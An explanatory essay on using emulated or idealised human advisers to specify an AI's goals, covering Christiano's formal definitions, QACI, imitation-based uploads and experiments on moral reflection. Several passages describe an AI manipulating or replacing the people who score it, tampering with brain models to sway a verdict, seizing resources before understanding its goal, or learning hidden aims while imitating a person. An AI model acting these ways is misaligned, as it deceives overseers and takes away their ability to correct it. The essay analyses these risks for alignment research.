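In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how everyone affected would feel, and is impartial, calm and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. Everyone is supposed to consult the same observer. An emulation of a real person could not be this observer, because it would start with that person's tastes and loyalties.

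In a theory Peter Railton published in 1986, each person's adviser is a fully informed version of themselves, and what is good for the person is what this adviser would want them to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

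The theory is about what the informed Lonnie wants for the ordinary Lonnie, not what he wants for himself. The informed Lonnie knows everything, so he has no use for a guidebook, but he might well want the ordinary Lonnie to buy one. Anyone consulting an emulated person would need to make the same distinction. After a thousand years, the adviser's own wishes might suit only a thousand-year-old emulation, so the living should ask what the adviser wants for them.

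*On the limits of idealized values* gives a general form of such views: something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealising procedure. The procedure could, for example, give the person all the relevant information or make them vividly aware of the facts. Anyone who uses the definition has to choose a procedure.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a procedure for all of humanity. Roughly, an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It should act where these wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, lists this among the candidates for an ideal solution but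 warns that it may be very difficult to implement.

Phrases like "grown up further together" are far too vague for a program. Christiano replaced them with a procedure that a computer could in principle carry out, but his procedure starts from a single person, so *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on these proposals, prefers Yudkowsky's version as more democratic.

### Running the person or estimating the answer

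A comment on *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* describes a choice between uploads and "a superintelligent modeler" to do the hard work. In both cases, the hope is to make an AI safe with one simple instruction. The usual alternative is to keep people constantly involved, for instance by having them rate the AI's answers during training.

*Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* describes a plan to speed up AI safety research by running copies of the researchers faster than human speed. Running people requires every step from preservation to a working model, and long reflection also requires accurate update rules. On the earlier estimates, a thousand years of thought would cost tens of billions of dollars. The advantage is that the living can ask the emulated adviser for reasons, test those reasons on other people, and stop if the answers become strange.

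The adviser's living conditions could also make the answer unreliable. A reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagined kidnapping someone and keeping them in a box until they solved a moral question. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill, or resentful enough to give a wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment might distract them or change their values. An emulated adviser who would be shut down after answering might think about little except their approaching death. Operators would therefore have to offer the adviser a decent life that continued after they answered.

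The other approach, in which an AI estimates the conclusion, is a form of indirect normativity. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining a number as "how many primes are smaller than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". The number is easy to define and too large to reach by counting, but mathematicians can estimate it very accurately because they have a theorem about how common primes are. No comparable theorem exists for what a person would think after a thousand years, so an AI's estimate could be much less accurate.

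### Christiano's 2012 definition

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the idea into a precise definition. It has five steps.

1. Collect detailed data, D, about one person's brain and behaviour.
2. Let H be the simplest program that reproduces D. This program stands in for the person. Given what the person sees and hears, it returns what they do.
3. Let T be an imagined computer with unlimited speed and memory. It needs only a mathematical description, such as a version of the programming language Python that never runs out of memory.
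4. Connect H to T, so that the imagined person can write programs, run them and read the results for as long as they like.
5. Let U be the number that the person finally enters.

In symbols:

H = the shortest program h that reproduces D

U = output(H, T)

AI's choice = the action a with the highest E[U | a]

E[U | a] is the AI's best estimate of U if it takes action a. The AI can make this estimate without running H or T, just as a mathematician can reason about the primes without listing them all.

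The imagined person has much more to work with than a question. *Superintelligence 21* notes in its summary of the proposal that the person can make copies of themselves. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano expects the person to begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. Its members could be copies of the person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed by simulating worlds like Earth.

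The AI's actions can affect U, even though U is the output of a fixed program that receives no messages from outside. This is because the imagined community has enough computing power to reconstruct the real world, including the AI and everything it does, and would enter a high number if the AI had behaved well. The AI knows that whatever it chooses will appear in that reconstruction, so it has a reason to choose well.

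Even simple mistakes at the keyboard must be guarded against. If the imagined person accidentally started a program that never ended, U would have no value. T could cancel any program that took longer than, say, a million years, but this limit could not be permanent because the community might eventually need to run something longer.

### Applying the definition to one decision

*Indirect decision theory*, another of Christiano's posts, gives a version that is easier to apply:

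U′(a) = how good the person would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI takes the action with the highest expected U′. Philosophers disagree about how to calculate the expected results of an action, and this version also leaves that question to the reflecting person. The person only needs to be about as wise as the AI, because consequences the AI can't foresee can't influence its choice.

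Suppose an AI must decide whether to launch the self-copying probes now or wait a century. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the person would conclude that only happiness matters, which favours an early start, and a 40 per cent chance that they would conclude that nobody should settle other galaxies without wide agreement. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Action | Only happiness matters (60%) | Agreement comes first (40%) | Expected score |
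|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Wait | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The AI waits, although it thinks the person would probably have favoured launching. With these scores, it would launch only if it were more than 93 per cent sure that the person would conclude that only happiness matters. It is cautious because launching wrongly would be far worse than waiting wrongly, so it needs no separate rule against hasty decisions. But this caution depends on accurate estimates. If the AI wrongly estimated that waiting would score 0.3 under either conclusion, it would launch at once.

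### Where the 2012 definition could fail

Christiano described the definition as, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without caveats. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The AI might be unable to estimate U. Christiano hoped that an AI as intelligent as people could reason about U as people do. For example, we can tell that almost anyone who thought about it for long would disapprove of torturing people. A reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* tested this hope by replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but does not reveal it. The definition would still pick out the same person, and we could still predict that this person would oppose torture. An AI given only the code could not work that out from the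 definition. So people's ability to reason about U does not show that an AI could do the same.

Christiano answered that the AI could use people's knowledge of one another, or simply ask them. The reader doubted that an early AI would know what to ask, or how to connect the replies to the formula. An AI that could not yet estimate U might also decide to gather as much computing power as possible, and do great damage before it learned that the person would have objected. Others in the discussion thought that an AI clever enough to take over the world would see that it should do so without destroying anything.

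The program H might not be a model of the person. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) warns that if the universe follows simple deterministic laws, the best description of a person's behaviour might be a description of the whole universe. If a more powerful agent were simulating the person, the program might describe that agent. Collecting more data rules out crude models of the person but not these programs, because they fit all the data. Nobody knows what they would output once connected to T.

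Researchers would not need to discover the update rules, because nobody runs H, but they would need recordings of the person over time. The shortest program that reproduces a single scan of a dead brain simply prints the scan, so the definition doesn't work for a preserved brain with no recordings unless someone adds a theory of how brains change from one moment to the next.

Researchers would also have to decide which parts of the imagined person's physical life to include, a seemingly technical decision that could change what the person concludes about ethics. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But people who have been hungry may care more about others who are, which is a reason to include it.

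The imagined person would soon notice that they had an infinitely powerful computer and must therefore be hypothetical. Christiano conceded that this discovery might change their view of how much hypothetical people matter. If they were selfish, they might score the AI on how well it served them instead of the living. They would also have to create their first companions alone without letting their own values drift.

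The AI might also influence the emulated people. They have to study its behaviour to score it, and it could behave in ways designed to affect their decisions. One suggestion was that they should not simulate the AI until they understand it well enough to do so safely. That only postpones the problem, because they still have to examine the AI before they can score it.

### Letting real people deliberate

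Christiano later replaced the imagined reflection with a real one. The AI would keep people safe, let them think in whatever way they liked, and gather resources to keep their options open. Once they knew what they wanted, the AI would do it. After a very long time, they would review everything the AI had seen and done, and score it from −1 to 1, where 0 means nothing morally relevant happened. The AI would try from the start to earn a high score.

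This approach does not depend on neuroscience at first. Christiano expects that most people would eventually become emulations, for speed and other advantages, but they would make that choice themselves during the deliberation. The AI's task is also easier because it can observe real people and ask them questions instead of reasoning about an imagined program.

The disadvantage is that the AI can now reach the people who will score it. It could earn a perfect score by manipulating them, or by replacing them with puppets. Christiano therefore suggested adding frequent checks, perhaps one for each hour. In each check, people compare themselves with who they were an hour earlier and estimate how much of what they valued has been lost. To keep the arithmetic simple, this version ignores negative outcomes, so the final score s runs from 0 to 1. The AI's total is a product:

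U = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ × s

Here, r is the share of value that survived each hour. If the AI replaced someone with a puppet, r for that hour would be about 0, and later praise could not raise the total.

Under this formula, tiny losses also compound into large ones. If each hour lost one millionth of the value, 92 per cent would remain after ten years but only 0.016 per cent after a thousand. To keep 90 per cent for a thousand years, the average hourly loss would have to stay below about one part in 80 million, and nobody could judge their own development that finely. Christiano thinks this way of combining the scores has many problems, but that the general direction seems promising.

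The checks also work only if people can detect whatever the AI can do to them. A person whom the AI had subtly misled might report that nothing was wrong. Christiano hopes to train AIs to answer questions honestly, so that people could ask what had happened to them, and he regards this as the central part of the safety problem.

In another version, people judge only their own near future and leave harder questions to their later selves. This keeps the AI's predictions close to ordinary life. But a later self might realise the AI had made a serious mistake long ago and have a reason to hide it, because admitting it could lead the AI to choose a different future in which that later self never existed.

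### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) is a proposal for building a long imagined reflection from one short real episode. Leake and Persson, of the AI safety group Orthogonal, worked out its mathematics.

1. Before the AI starts, a program fills a file with about a gigabyte of random data and shows it to a user. This file is the "question".
2. The user spends a day at the computer and then saves an "answer" file.
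3. The AI starts. Its goal depends on what the user would have answered if the question file had contained a real request, such as "return a good scoring of actions".
4. The imagined user doesn't have to finish in a day. They can write down their progress and ask for another episode in which those notes are the question.

Let Q(x) be the answer the user would have given if the file had contained x. The chain starts with the first request, x₀, and continues with x₁ = Q(x₀), x₂ = Q(x₁), and so on, until an answer begins with an agreed phrase meaning "finished". The rest of that answer is a formula, which becomes the AI's goal.

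The real question and answer mark one place and time in the history of the universe, because a gigabyte of random data is almost certain to be unique. The AI learns nothing about the user's values from them, but it can use any other evidence it can find to learn how the user thinks.

To replace the question, the definition uses a pair of programs, f and g. Program f divides the state of the world, w, into the contents of the file, b, and everything else, τ. Program g puts the two back together:

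f(w) = (b, τ)

w′ = g(x, τ)

The new state w′ is the real world with x in the file instead of b. Many strange pairs of programs would also satisfy these equations, including some that change the user as well as the file. Leake and Persson therefore give more weight to programs that are short and fast, and to altered worlds whose past resembles the real one. To find the answer, the AI looks for a file that begins with a code calculated from both the question and the answer, so that it doesn't mistake an older file for the reply.

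QACI avoids two of the problems with the 2012 definition. The imagined user sits in an ordinary room on an ordinary day, so the AI only has to predict how a person behaves in familiar conditions. The episode also happened before the AI started, so the AI cannot manipulate the user during it. The AI does not need neuroscience at the start, but it could scan the user's brain later to improve its estimates. If the user had died by then, a preserved brain might serve instead.

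A thousand years of thought would take about 365,000 one-day episodes. The user begins each one as the person who sat down that morning, with no memory of the others. This prevents the slow drift that faulty update rules could cause, but it also prevents the user from mastering a subject over many days. The user is much like an AI model with frozen weights and a notebook, except that the user can learn normally within each day.

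The notebook is also too long to read. A gigabyte holds about a billion characters, and someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through less than a thousandth of it. Later users would have to trust summaries and software written by earlier ones. A persuasive mistake could spread through the notes without anyone rechecking the original argument.

Small accidents matter in such a long chain. A user might drop a cup on the keyboard, and the AI might treat the resulting nonsense as a formula. If each episode had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, a chain of 365,000 episodes would have a 31 per cent chance of at least one. Leake proposes sending slightly different versions of each question to a thousand imagined users and filtering out the damaged answers. This would not help if something in the imagined outside world affected all the users, such as another dangerous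 AI that broke into their computers and wrote the answers.

The definition could also locate the wrong file, or change the world in an unintended way. Critics add that QACI assumes an AI that will faithfully pursue any formula, and that nobody can build one. Even such an AI would at first have only a rough idea of what the formula required. Leake hopes it would realise early that the user would not want it to cause damage, and would act carefully while it improved its estimate. It might instead do nothing, because it could never be sure enough that an action was safe.

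### Uploading by imitation

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) proposes training an AI to imitate one living person so closely that it becomes an approximate upload. Its premise is that an emulated person is the only clear example of a mind that could become more capable than someone and still share their values. If no one can scan a brain well enough to emulate it, an AI might still learn to emulate the person by observing them.

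Ordinary imitation has a weakness because predicting someone can be harder than being them, a point the proposal takes from Yudkowsky. Suppose a person would say yes to an invitation 70 per cent of the time. A program can act like that person by giving one believable answer, but to do well in training it must estimate the 70 per cent. For complicated behaviour, that means weighing up many things the person might do. Training could therefore produce a program that is more intelligent than the person and imitates them perfectly while having its own aims.

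The proposed remedy is to give the program recordings of the person's brain and body. If the recordings show enough of what the brain was doing just before an action, the action is nearly certain, and predicting it should take no more computation than simulating the person. But the program might then learn only to read off decisions the brain had already made. To prevent this, the trainers would supply recordings from longer and longer before each action, so that the program had to reproduce more of the person's thinking. They would also start with an untrained network, because a large existing model might already be more capable than the person.

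This approach needs detailed recordings from a living volunteer rather than a connectome, so it cannot be used for a brain already in storage. Current implants record from far too few neurons to capture most of what determines the volunteer's next action.

According to the proposal, the biggest obstacle is the outside world. If the volunteer is talking to a friend, a program predicting the conversation has to predict the friend as well. It would then be learning about the world in general, which could make it more capable than the volunteer in ways that nobody wanted. The volunteer would therefore have to work in a carefully controlled setting, where the program received everything that could affect their behaviour. It is unclear how difficult this would be.

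The program must also behave like the person in situations that never came up in training, and a thousand years of reflection would consist almost entirely of such situations. The author treats this as a fairly conventional machine learning problem. A commenter replied that the problem is notorious and that there has been little theoretical or practical progress on it. The program would also have to learn as the person does, which again raises the problem of update rules. The author suspects that even a good copy would drift from the original over time and would have to keep studying the original to remain a good representative.

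A program that successfully imitates a volunteer might still be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it could match the volunteer's behavior without copying the causal steps in their brain. Proponents hope that brain recordings would make it easiest for the program to predict the volunteer by copying those steps. Researchers could test whether it had done so only by comparing its internal workings with the volunteer's brain.

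Another commenter describes a cheaper approximate upload, made by giving a language model a very long prompt about one person, and reports surprisingly good results. As with the model trained on a diary, its answers about anything the prompt leaves out are only guesses.

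## Whether very long reflection would give answers worth following

A thousand years of thought would probably rid an emulated person of most of the factual mistakes and bad arguments they started with, so their conclusion would be worth hearing. It is less clear whether anyone should follow it, because the conclusion could depend on the order in which they met the arguments, on slow changes in their character, or on the interests of whoever chose what they read. Several ten-year reflections, with fresh copies checking the results, seem more trustworthy than a single run of a thousand years.

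### Why more thought should improve an answer

Most people trust a desire formed with the facts in view over one formed without them. Loeb (1995) calls this the epistemic intuition, and it is hard to justify. David Enoch compares reflection to servicing a watch. A new battery makes a watch more reliable because there is a correct time for it to match. If the time were whatever the watch showed, nobody would have that reason to change the battery. Likewise, if what is good for a person is whatever they would want after reflection, there is no separate right answer for reflection to approach. Enoch therefore sees little reason to prefer the reflective answer to the person's current one.

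Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the purpose of idealising is to show people what their options are really like. To find out which ice cream someone prefers, a tester has the person cleanse their palate between flavours and varies the order. The tester can do this without believing that any flavour is the correct one.

This works well for the early part of a long reflection. In the earlier example of self-copying probes, an emulated person could spend years learning what an early launch or a long delay would involve. They would then still have to decide how much happiness and agreement matter, and no fact about galaxies would settle that. Anyone who thinks such questions have correct answers that don't depend on what people want has more reason to support the remaining centuries of reflection. But they must also believe that long thought gets closer to those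 answers, and nobody has a way to check whether it does.

### Copies of one person could reach different answers

Living a certain life can change what a person values, whereas tasting peach ice cream doesn't make someone love peach. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives the examples of choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between business and the arts. Whichever life people choose, they come to value some of what it contains.

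Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, describes a harder case from it, a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who fully appreciated both would need to be so changeable that they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati has not shown that such an adviser is impossible. He also points out that the argument only affects theories that require the adviser to know everything about the options, not theories that require only as much as the person is capable of knowing. An emulated person could only ever meet this weaker standard, which does not specify what they should learn first.

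In 1994 Sobel raised a related problem, called "too many voices". People's outlooks change, so a person has one idealised adviser for each moment of their life, and these advisers may disagree. The date of the scan would fix one starting point for an emulated person, but each reading list would create a new adviser, and just ten arguments can be read in about 3.6 million different orders.

Experiments show that the order in which moral cases are presented can affect even philosophers' judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two cases in random order. In "Switch", someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. The other case was either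 "Push", in which someone saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar, or "Drop", which uses a trapdoor instead of a push. Participants scored each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

Participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a move from mildly good to mildly bad. The share who gave Switch and Push the same score was 24 per cent when Switch came first and 45 per cent when Push did. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who gave their two cases equal scores rose from 26 to 56 per cent. That was a larger shift than among other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

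The researchers also tested whether wording affected people's choices. Participants read about a disaster that would kill hundreds of people, and chose between saving a fixed number for certain and gambling on saving everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the text described the options by how many would die, and 32 per cent did when it described the same options by how many would be saved. The figures for the other participants were 83 and 43 per cent.

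Half the participants were told to wait 15 seconds before answering and were encouraged to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Their median time on the first boxcar case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the rest. Asking them to reflect did not reduce the effects of order or wording. Neither did familiarity with the problems or having held a stable opinion about them beforehand.

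Ninety-eight seconds of reflection is weak evidence about what a thousand years would do. Order effects matter for long reflection mainly if they change the principles that guide later thinking, and the evidence that they do is weak. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order of cases also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means to an end as worse than killing them as a side effect. After one order 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed it, and after the other 46 per cent did. In the later study the effect had disappeared, with figures of 59 and 62 per cent.

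Expertise may help with some kinds of bias. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Across all five, framing influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. In one case, a man could divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, but the philosophers' answers did not clearly depend on this. Wiegmann conceded in the comments that this result would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can predict by reasoning alone where philosophers will do better.

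None of these participants could forget the first case before judging the second, but the operators of an emulated person could restart a saved copy and show it the cases in reverse order. If the answers differed, they would know that order was responsible.

### Why more time might not bring the copies together

Long reflection would remove the effect of the order in which someone hears arguments if later arguments eventually outweighed earlier ones, but it would make that effect permanent if early conclusions determined which later arguments seemed convincing.

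In a simple model of reflection, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Red balls stand for arguments that favour one moral view and blue balls for arguments that favour its rival, so each argument a person accepts makes similar ones more persuasive. After thousands of draws, the proportion of red balls hardly changes, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Copies who reflected this way would each reach a stable opinion, but they would not tend to agree with one another.

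Nobody knows how closely human reflection resembles the urn. A single run could not show this, because the operators would see an adviser who had stopped changing their mind whether or not the resemblance was close.

One response is to let the copies vote. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author consider a "parliament" of versions of one person, taken from different starting times and developed along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. They defend it only as a way to learn roughly what the person values, which does not require a perfect answer in every case. The parliament would be rather arbitrary as a definition of what is good for the person.

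Someone must still choose the voting rule, and copies who disagree about the rule can't settle that by voting. The choice matters less when the result is lopsided, since almost any rule will reject a plan that 97 of 100 copies reject. But if the copies split 52 to 48 over whether to create more people or make existing people happier, the result depends on the rule, and the operators should leave the question open.

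The copies might also disagree and all be worth following. A person choosing among a hundred excellent futures could pick one at random and do very well. This is a reasonable attitude for someone whose values are still unsettled. Someone already certain that animal suffering matters a great deal has more to lose, because the order of their reading alone may have led some copies to stop caring about it.

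### What centuries could do to a mind

The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, so there is no evidence about how a human mind behaves after several centuries. Someone scanned at 60 who then thought for a thousand years would have spent less than 6 per cent of their life in a human body.

The table gives a toy model of value drift in which a person's values become 1 per cent less similar to their starting values each year. This rate is made up. In the last column, 60 per cent of the person's values never change and the rest drift.

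| Subjective years | Everything drifts | A fixed core of 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 60% |

If all of a person's values drift, almost none of the original values remain after a thousand years. Even at a tenth of that rate, only 37 per cent would remain. After a thousand years, an adviser can therefore speak for the original person only if something keeps the most important values stable. This could be a steady temperament or regular contact with people who share those values.

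The model counts every change as a loss, which is too harsh. A slave-owner in 1750 who came to see slavery as an atrocity would score badly. The value drift that matters is change the person would not have endorsed at the start, and a similarity score can't distinguish that from learning.

The adviser might also go mad. Sobel thought the most plausible way to compare many lives fairly was to live each one, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But he objected that the recovered memories might be too unlike the lives as the person had lived them, and that the process might drive the person insane. crazy88 adds that requiring the adviser to be sane might not help, because anyone who could go through this and stay sane might be too different from the original person to speak for them.

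A parliament avoids the amnesia because each copy lives only one life, but no member has experienced all the options. If most long lives end in madness, choosing members at random could also produce what the essay calls a "vote by the mad".

Less dramatic failures, such as obsession with a single idea, boredom or a loss of interest in the living, seem more likely than madness and harder to notice. Errors in the update rules could add to them.

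Even a sane adviser might become a poor judge of ordinary lives. Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to a far richer life might decide that the original person would be better off dead, much as someone might judge life after a severe brain injury against life before it. The parliament does not clearly solve this. As Murphy (1999) quotes him, Sobel also holds that the limits such theories remove help shape how people value anything at all. For example, an adviser who will never grow old may misjudge how much a parent should give up to be at home while the children are small.

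Rosati also argues that such an adviser would lack authority over the person they advise. Norlin compares this to the way someone who hates chocolate need not order the chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want it. Norlin considers it an empirical question whether real people would care what their adviser wanted for them.

The living might well stop caring about the advice if they could not understand it. Suppose that in year 900 the adviser recommends turning the galaxies into something that no language has a word for, and says the closest comparison is a chess game without players. The adviser may have discovered something wonderful or may have gone wrong, and would sound equally confident either way. The living could reasonably decline, but an AI with the adviser's conclusion as its goal would carry out the recommendation.

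### Resets, relays, committees and stopping rules

The operators could save a copy of the emulation on the first day and later ask it to judge the older self's conclusions. This is a better test than asking the older self, because almost any process that changes people's values, including brainwashing, can leave them glad that it happened.

Having a fresh copy check the conclusions works best when they resemble mathematical proofs, which can take centuries to find and a week to verify. If the fresh copy can follow the argument and accepts it, the length of the search hardly matters. If following the argument requires 300 years of experience, the fresh copy must either accept it on trust or live through the same changes and so stop being fresh.

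In a relay, each copy works for a limited time and leaves notes for the next, which starts from the original scan. A limit of ten years would give each copy time to master a subject, unlike the one-day episodes in QACI. In the toy model, a copy would still be 90 per cent similar to the original when it stopped. If each copy spent a year reading its predecessor's notes and a year writing its own, handovers would take up a fifth of the time.

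A relay keeps the person from drifting, but the notes can still drift. If three readers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of rejecting a bad idea, it gets past all of them one time in a thousand. But identical copies with the same notes are far from independent, so an argument that fooled one would probably fool the others. The operators could reduce this problem by giving some copies the arguments without the conclusions and telling others to argue against the notes.

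A committee of different people has more varied blind spots. But its verdict is no longer one person's own judgement under better conditions, which was part of the original attraction. A person who disagreed with the committee could fairly object that the verdict came from strangers.

Someone must also decide when the adviser should stop reflecting. Any fixed limit seems arbitrary, because the adviser could always be given another century, or another hundred copies to check their reasoning. Waiting until the answer stops changing seems less arbitrary, but an answer can settle without being right, as in the urn example. A more cautious rule would stop the run when a fresh copy could no longer follow the adviser's reasons, or when the adviser failed tests of memory and mood.

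The operators should fix the rule for when to stop the reflection in advance. Suppose they check once a year and secretly intend to stop as soon as the adviser agrees with them. If the adviser has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing at each check, independently of the others, the operators have a 92 per cent chance of getting the answer they want within 50 years.

### Bad arguments and an AI with a stake in the verdict

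A person who reads for a thousand years has many chances to encounter an argument that is wrong but very persuasive. If the chance of being permanently converted by such an argument were one in a thousand each year, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be 63 per cent. More time helps a person correct some mistakes, but it also increases the chance of making one that prevents its own correction.

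It is hard to say which changes of mind to count as mistakes. Suppose nine in ten people who spend a year in a certain monastery come out believing that family ties are an illusion. The monks may have taught them something true or worn them down. One possible test is whether the same methods could have produced the opposite belief. If an orator can persuade an audience of anything, the audience's agreement is no evidence that the orator's claims are true. But people's love of their home town would also fail this test, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The test would also miss misleading messages that persuade only through their particular content, because the same method could not produce the opposite belief.

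Copies of an emulated person could offer some protection. One copy could read a dangerous book while the others watched for changes, and they could discard that copy's conclusions if it started acting strangely. In an online exchange about indirect normativity, one participant argued that people can handle any failure they foresee by warning the reflecting person about it. Another replied that an idealised person might notice a problem only after it had altered them, and wanted many people to look for flaws before anyone started the process.

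The danger is greater if an AI gains from the verdict. In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's definition, one participant objected that the AI would have a reason to make the imagined human write down an easy goal. The imagined human receives no messages, but may reason about how the AI will behave. If the AI were the kind that causes enormous damage whenever its goal is difficult, the human might choose an easy goal to prevent this.

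Delaying any study of the AI, as suggested earlier, would give the imagined people time to prepare but would not remove the AI's incentive.

If the emulation were real, the AI would have easier ways to influence its verdict. Human emulation will probably come after superintelligence, so an AI is likely to have traced the adviser's neurons, estimated the update rules and designed the computer. It might also choose the adviser's books and summarise the news. An AI that wanted a particular verdict could slightly alter any of this work. The operators could settle the library and the question before the AI was involved, and have systems from rival developers inspect the work. But reliably catching a superintelligence tampering with a brain model would require having already solved much of the problem of controlling it.

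### Choosing the person

If copies of one person can diverge, different people can presumably diverge further. The choice of whose brain to emulate may therefore partly determine the answer. The person also needs enough ability to make progress, and nobody knows how much is enough. One early supporter of Christiano's approach worried that a village fool would fail, and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed.

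Religious people would have good reason to object to a panel chosen for skill in philosophy, because academic philosophers are much more likely than the public to be atheists. Choosing people at random would be more representative but would include some who are cruel or uninterested in the task. The need for a well-preserved brain further limits who could be chosen.

Power might also corrupt whoever is chosen. A modest person who learns that their opinion will govern the future may begin to enjoy the power, or discover that they care more about themselves and their friends than they had thought. These feelings would have a thousand years to grow. People who want power are also more likely to volunteer.

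It would be better for the operators to give the adviser less power than to hide the purpose of the reflection. A clever adviser would probably guess the purpose, and deceiving someone for centuries is a poor way to get honest help. If the living can reject the advice, the adviser has less to gain from a selfish answer, and choosing the wrong person does less harm. Having several advisers from different traditions would also help, provided that none could act alone.

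### Philosophical work that nobody can postpone

The critic who compared Christiano's plan to building a city on the Moon also complained more broadly that researchers were handing the hard part to imaginary people. He thought they should find out how human beings make decisions, work out how to improve that process by its own standards, and build the result into an AI, rather than skip this work by telling an uploaded researcher to solve the problem.

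Another participant replied that only the indirect approach offered a workable way to make progress, and invited him to propose a direct one. That was a fair reply in 2012, and the direct approach also has a gap. To improve human decision-making "by its own standards", researchers must decide which standards count when a person's standards conflict, and an emulated person would face much the same problem.

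The complaint is still partly right, because living people must first choose the person who will reflect, their surroundings, what they read, and the rules for voting and stopping, all of which can affect the verdict. They can't leave these choices to the adviser, whose judgement depends on them. Delegation is most useful where people agree on what would count as a good answer and lack only the time to find it, and least useful where they disagree about what good reasoning is.

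### How ordinary reflection compares

Most of these difficulties also affect living people, including the philosophers in the experiments. Over a thousand years, a society would pass through about 40 generations, and nothing guarantees that the last would share the values of the first. Propaganda works on voters, and those who write a constitution choose starting conditions for everyone after them. Anyone who rejects an emulated adviser because the conclusions of reflection depend on the path it takes should be equally doubtful about leaving the question to their descendants.

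The emulated person has some advantages over a society, which can't restart from a saved copy or read its books in a different order. The main disadvantages are the unknown effects of extreme age and the operators' control over everything the person sees. Misleading a whole society at once is harder because its millions of members have different sources of information. A society also usually has time to notice and abandon a bad idea, unless it has used the idea to do something irreversible.

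### What agreement between copies would show

Suppose the operators run a hundred copies of one person for ten years each, with no contact between copies and the arguments given to each in a random order, and all of them reach the same conclusion. The operators could then be fairly confident that reading order did not produce the answer, because if even 3 per cent of the possible orders led to a different conclusion, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one copy would disagree. Running all hundred copies for a thousand years each would cost a hundred times as much, or $7 trillion at the prices estimated earlier.

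The copies could all agree and still be wrong, because they share a brain, a childhood, a library and a set of update rules, and a fault in any of these could mislead all of them. They might also no longer agree in year 500. If they had talked to one another, their agreement would be weaker evidence, because one persuasive copy could have convinced the rest.

Agreement between copies of very different people would be stronger evidence. If copies of a Buddhist nun, a Texan rancher and a Marxist historian separately reached the same conclusion, their upbringings would be unlikely to explain it. But they might still agree because they share human biology, or because the operators gave them the same library.

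A split among copies of one person would be easier to interpret. If copies made from the same scan divided evenly, and the operators could find no fault in the runs, then the person's initial values did not settle the question. Following whichever copy finished first would be little better than choosing an answer at random.

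## Identity, consciousness and the treatment of emulated people

An emulated person could give good advice without being conscious or being the same person whose brain was scanned. But someone who hopes to live on as an emulation needs it to be both. No known test can show whether an emulation is conscious, and philosophers disagree about whether it would be the same person. Operators would therefore have to decide how to treat emulated people without knowing whether they can suffer. Many of the checks that would make the advice more reliable, such as restarting copies and monitoring them for changes, would wrong an ordinary person if done without consent.

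### Judgement, consciousness and survival

Suppose Ruth, a retired judge, dies and a laboratory emulates her preserved brain. People might ask whether the emulation reaches the conclusions Ruth would have reached, whether it has any experiences, and whether Ruth herself has survived. The fidelity tests described earlier directly address only the first question.

If the emulation writes the opinion that Ruth would have written, the opinion is just as useful whether or not the emulation is conscious. The exception is advice about emulation itself. If people asked whether they should upload too, an unconscious emulation might describe its life as delightful, because Ruth would have said so if she had enjoyed living as an emulation.

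On most views, survival requires all three. A copy with none of Ruth's convictions would be a poor way for her to live on, and Chalmers (2010) says in *The Singularity* that without consciousness an uploaded person would arguably not exist at all. Even a conscious copy with the same character as Ruth might be a different person.

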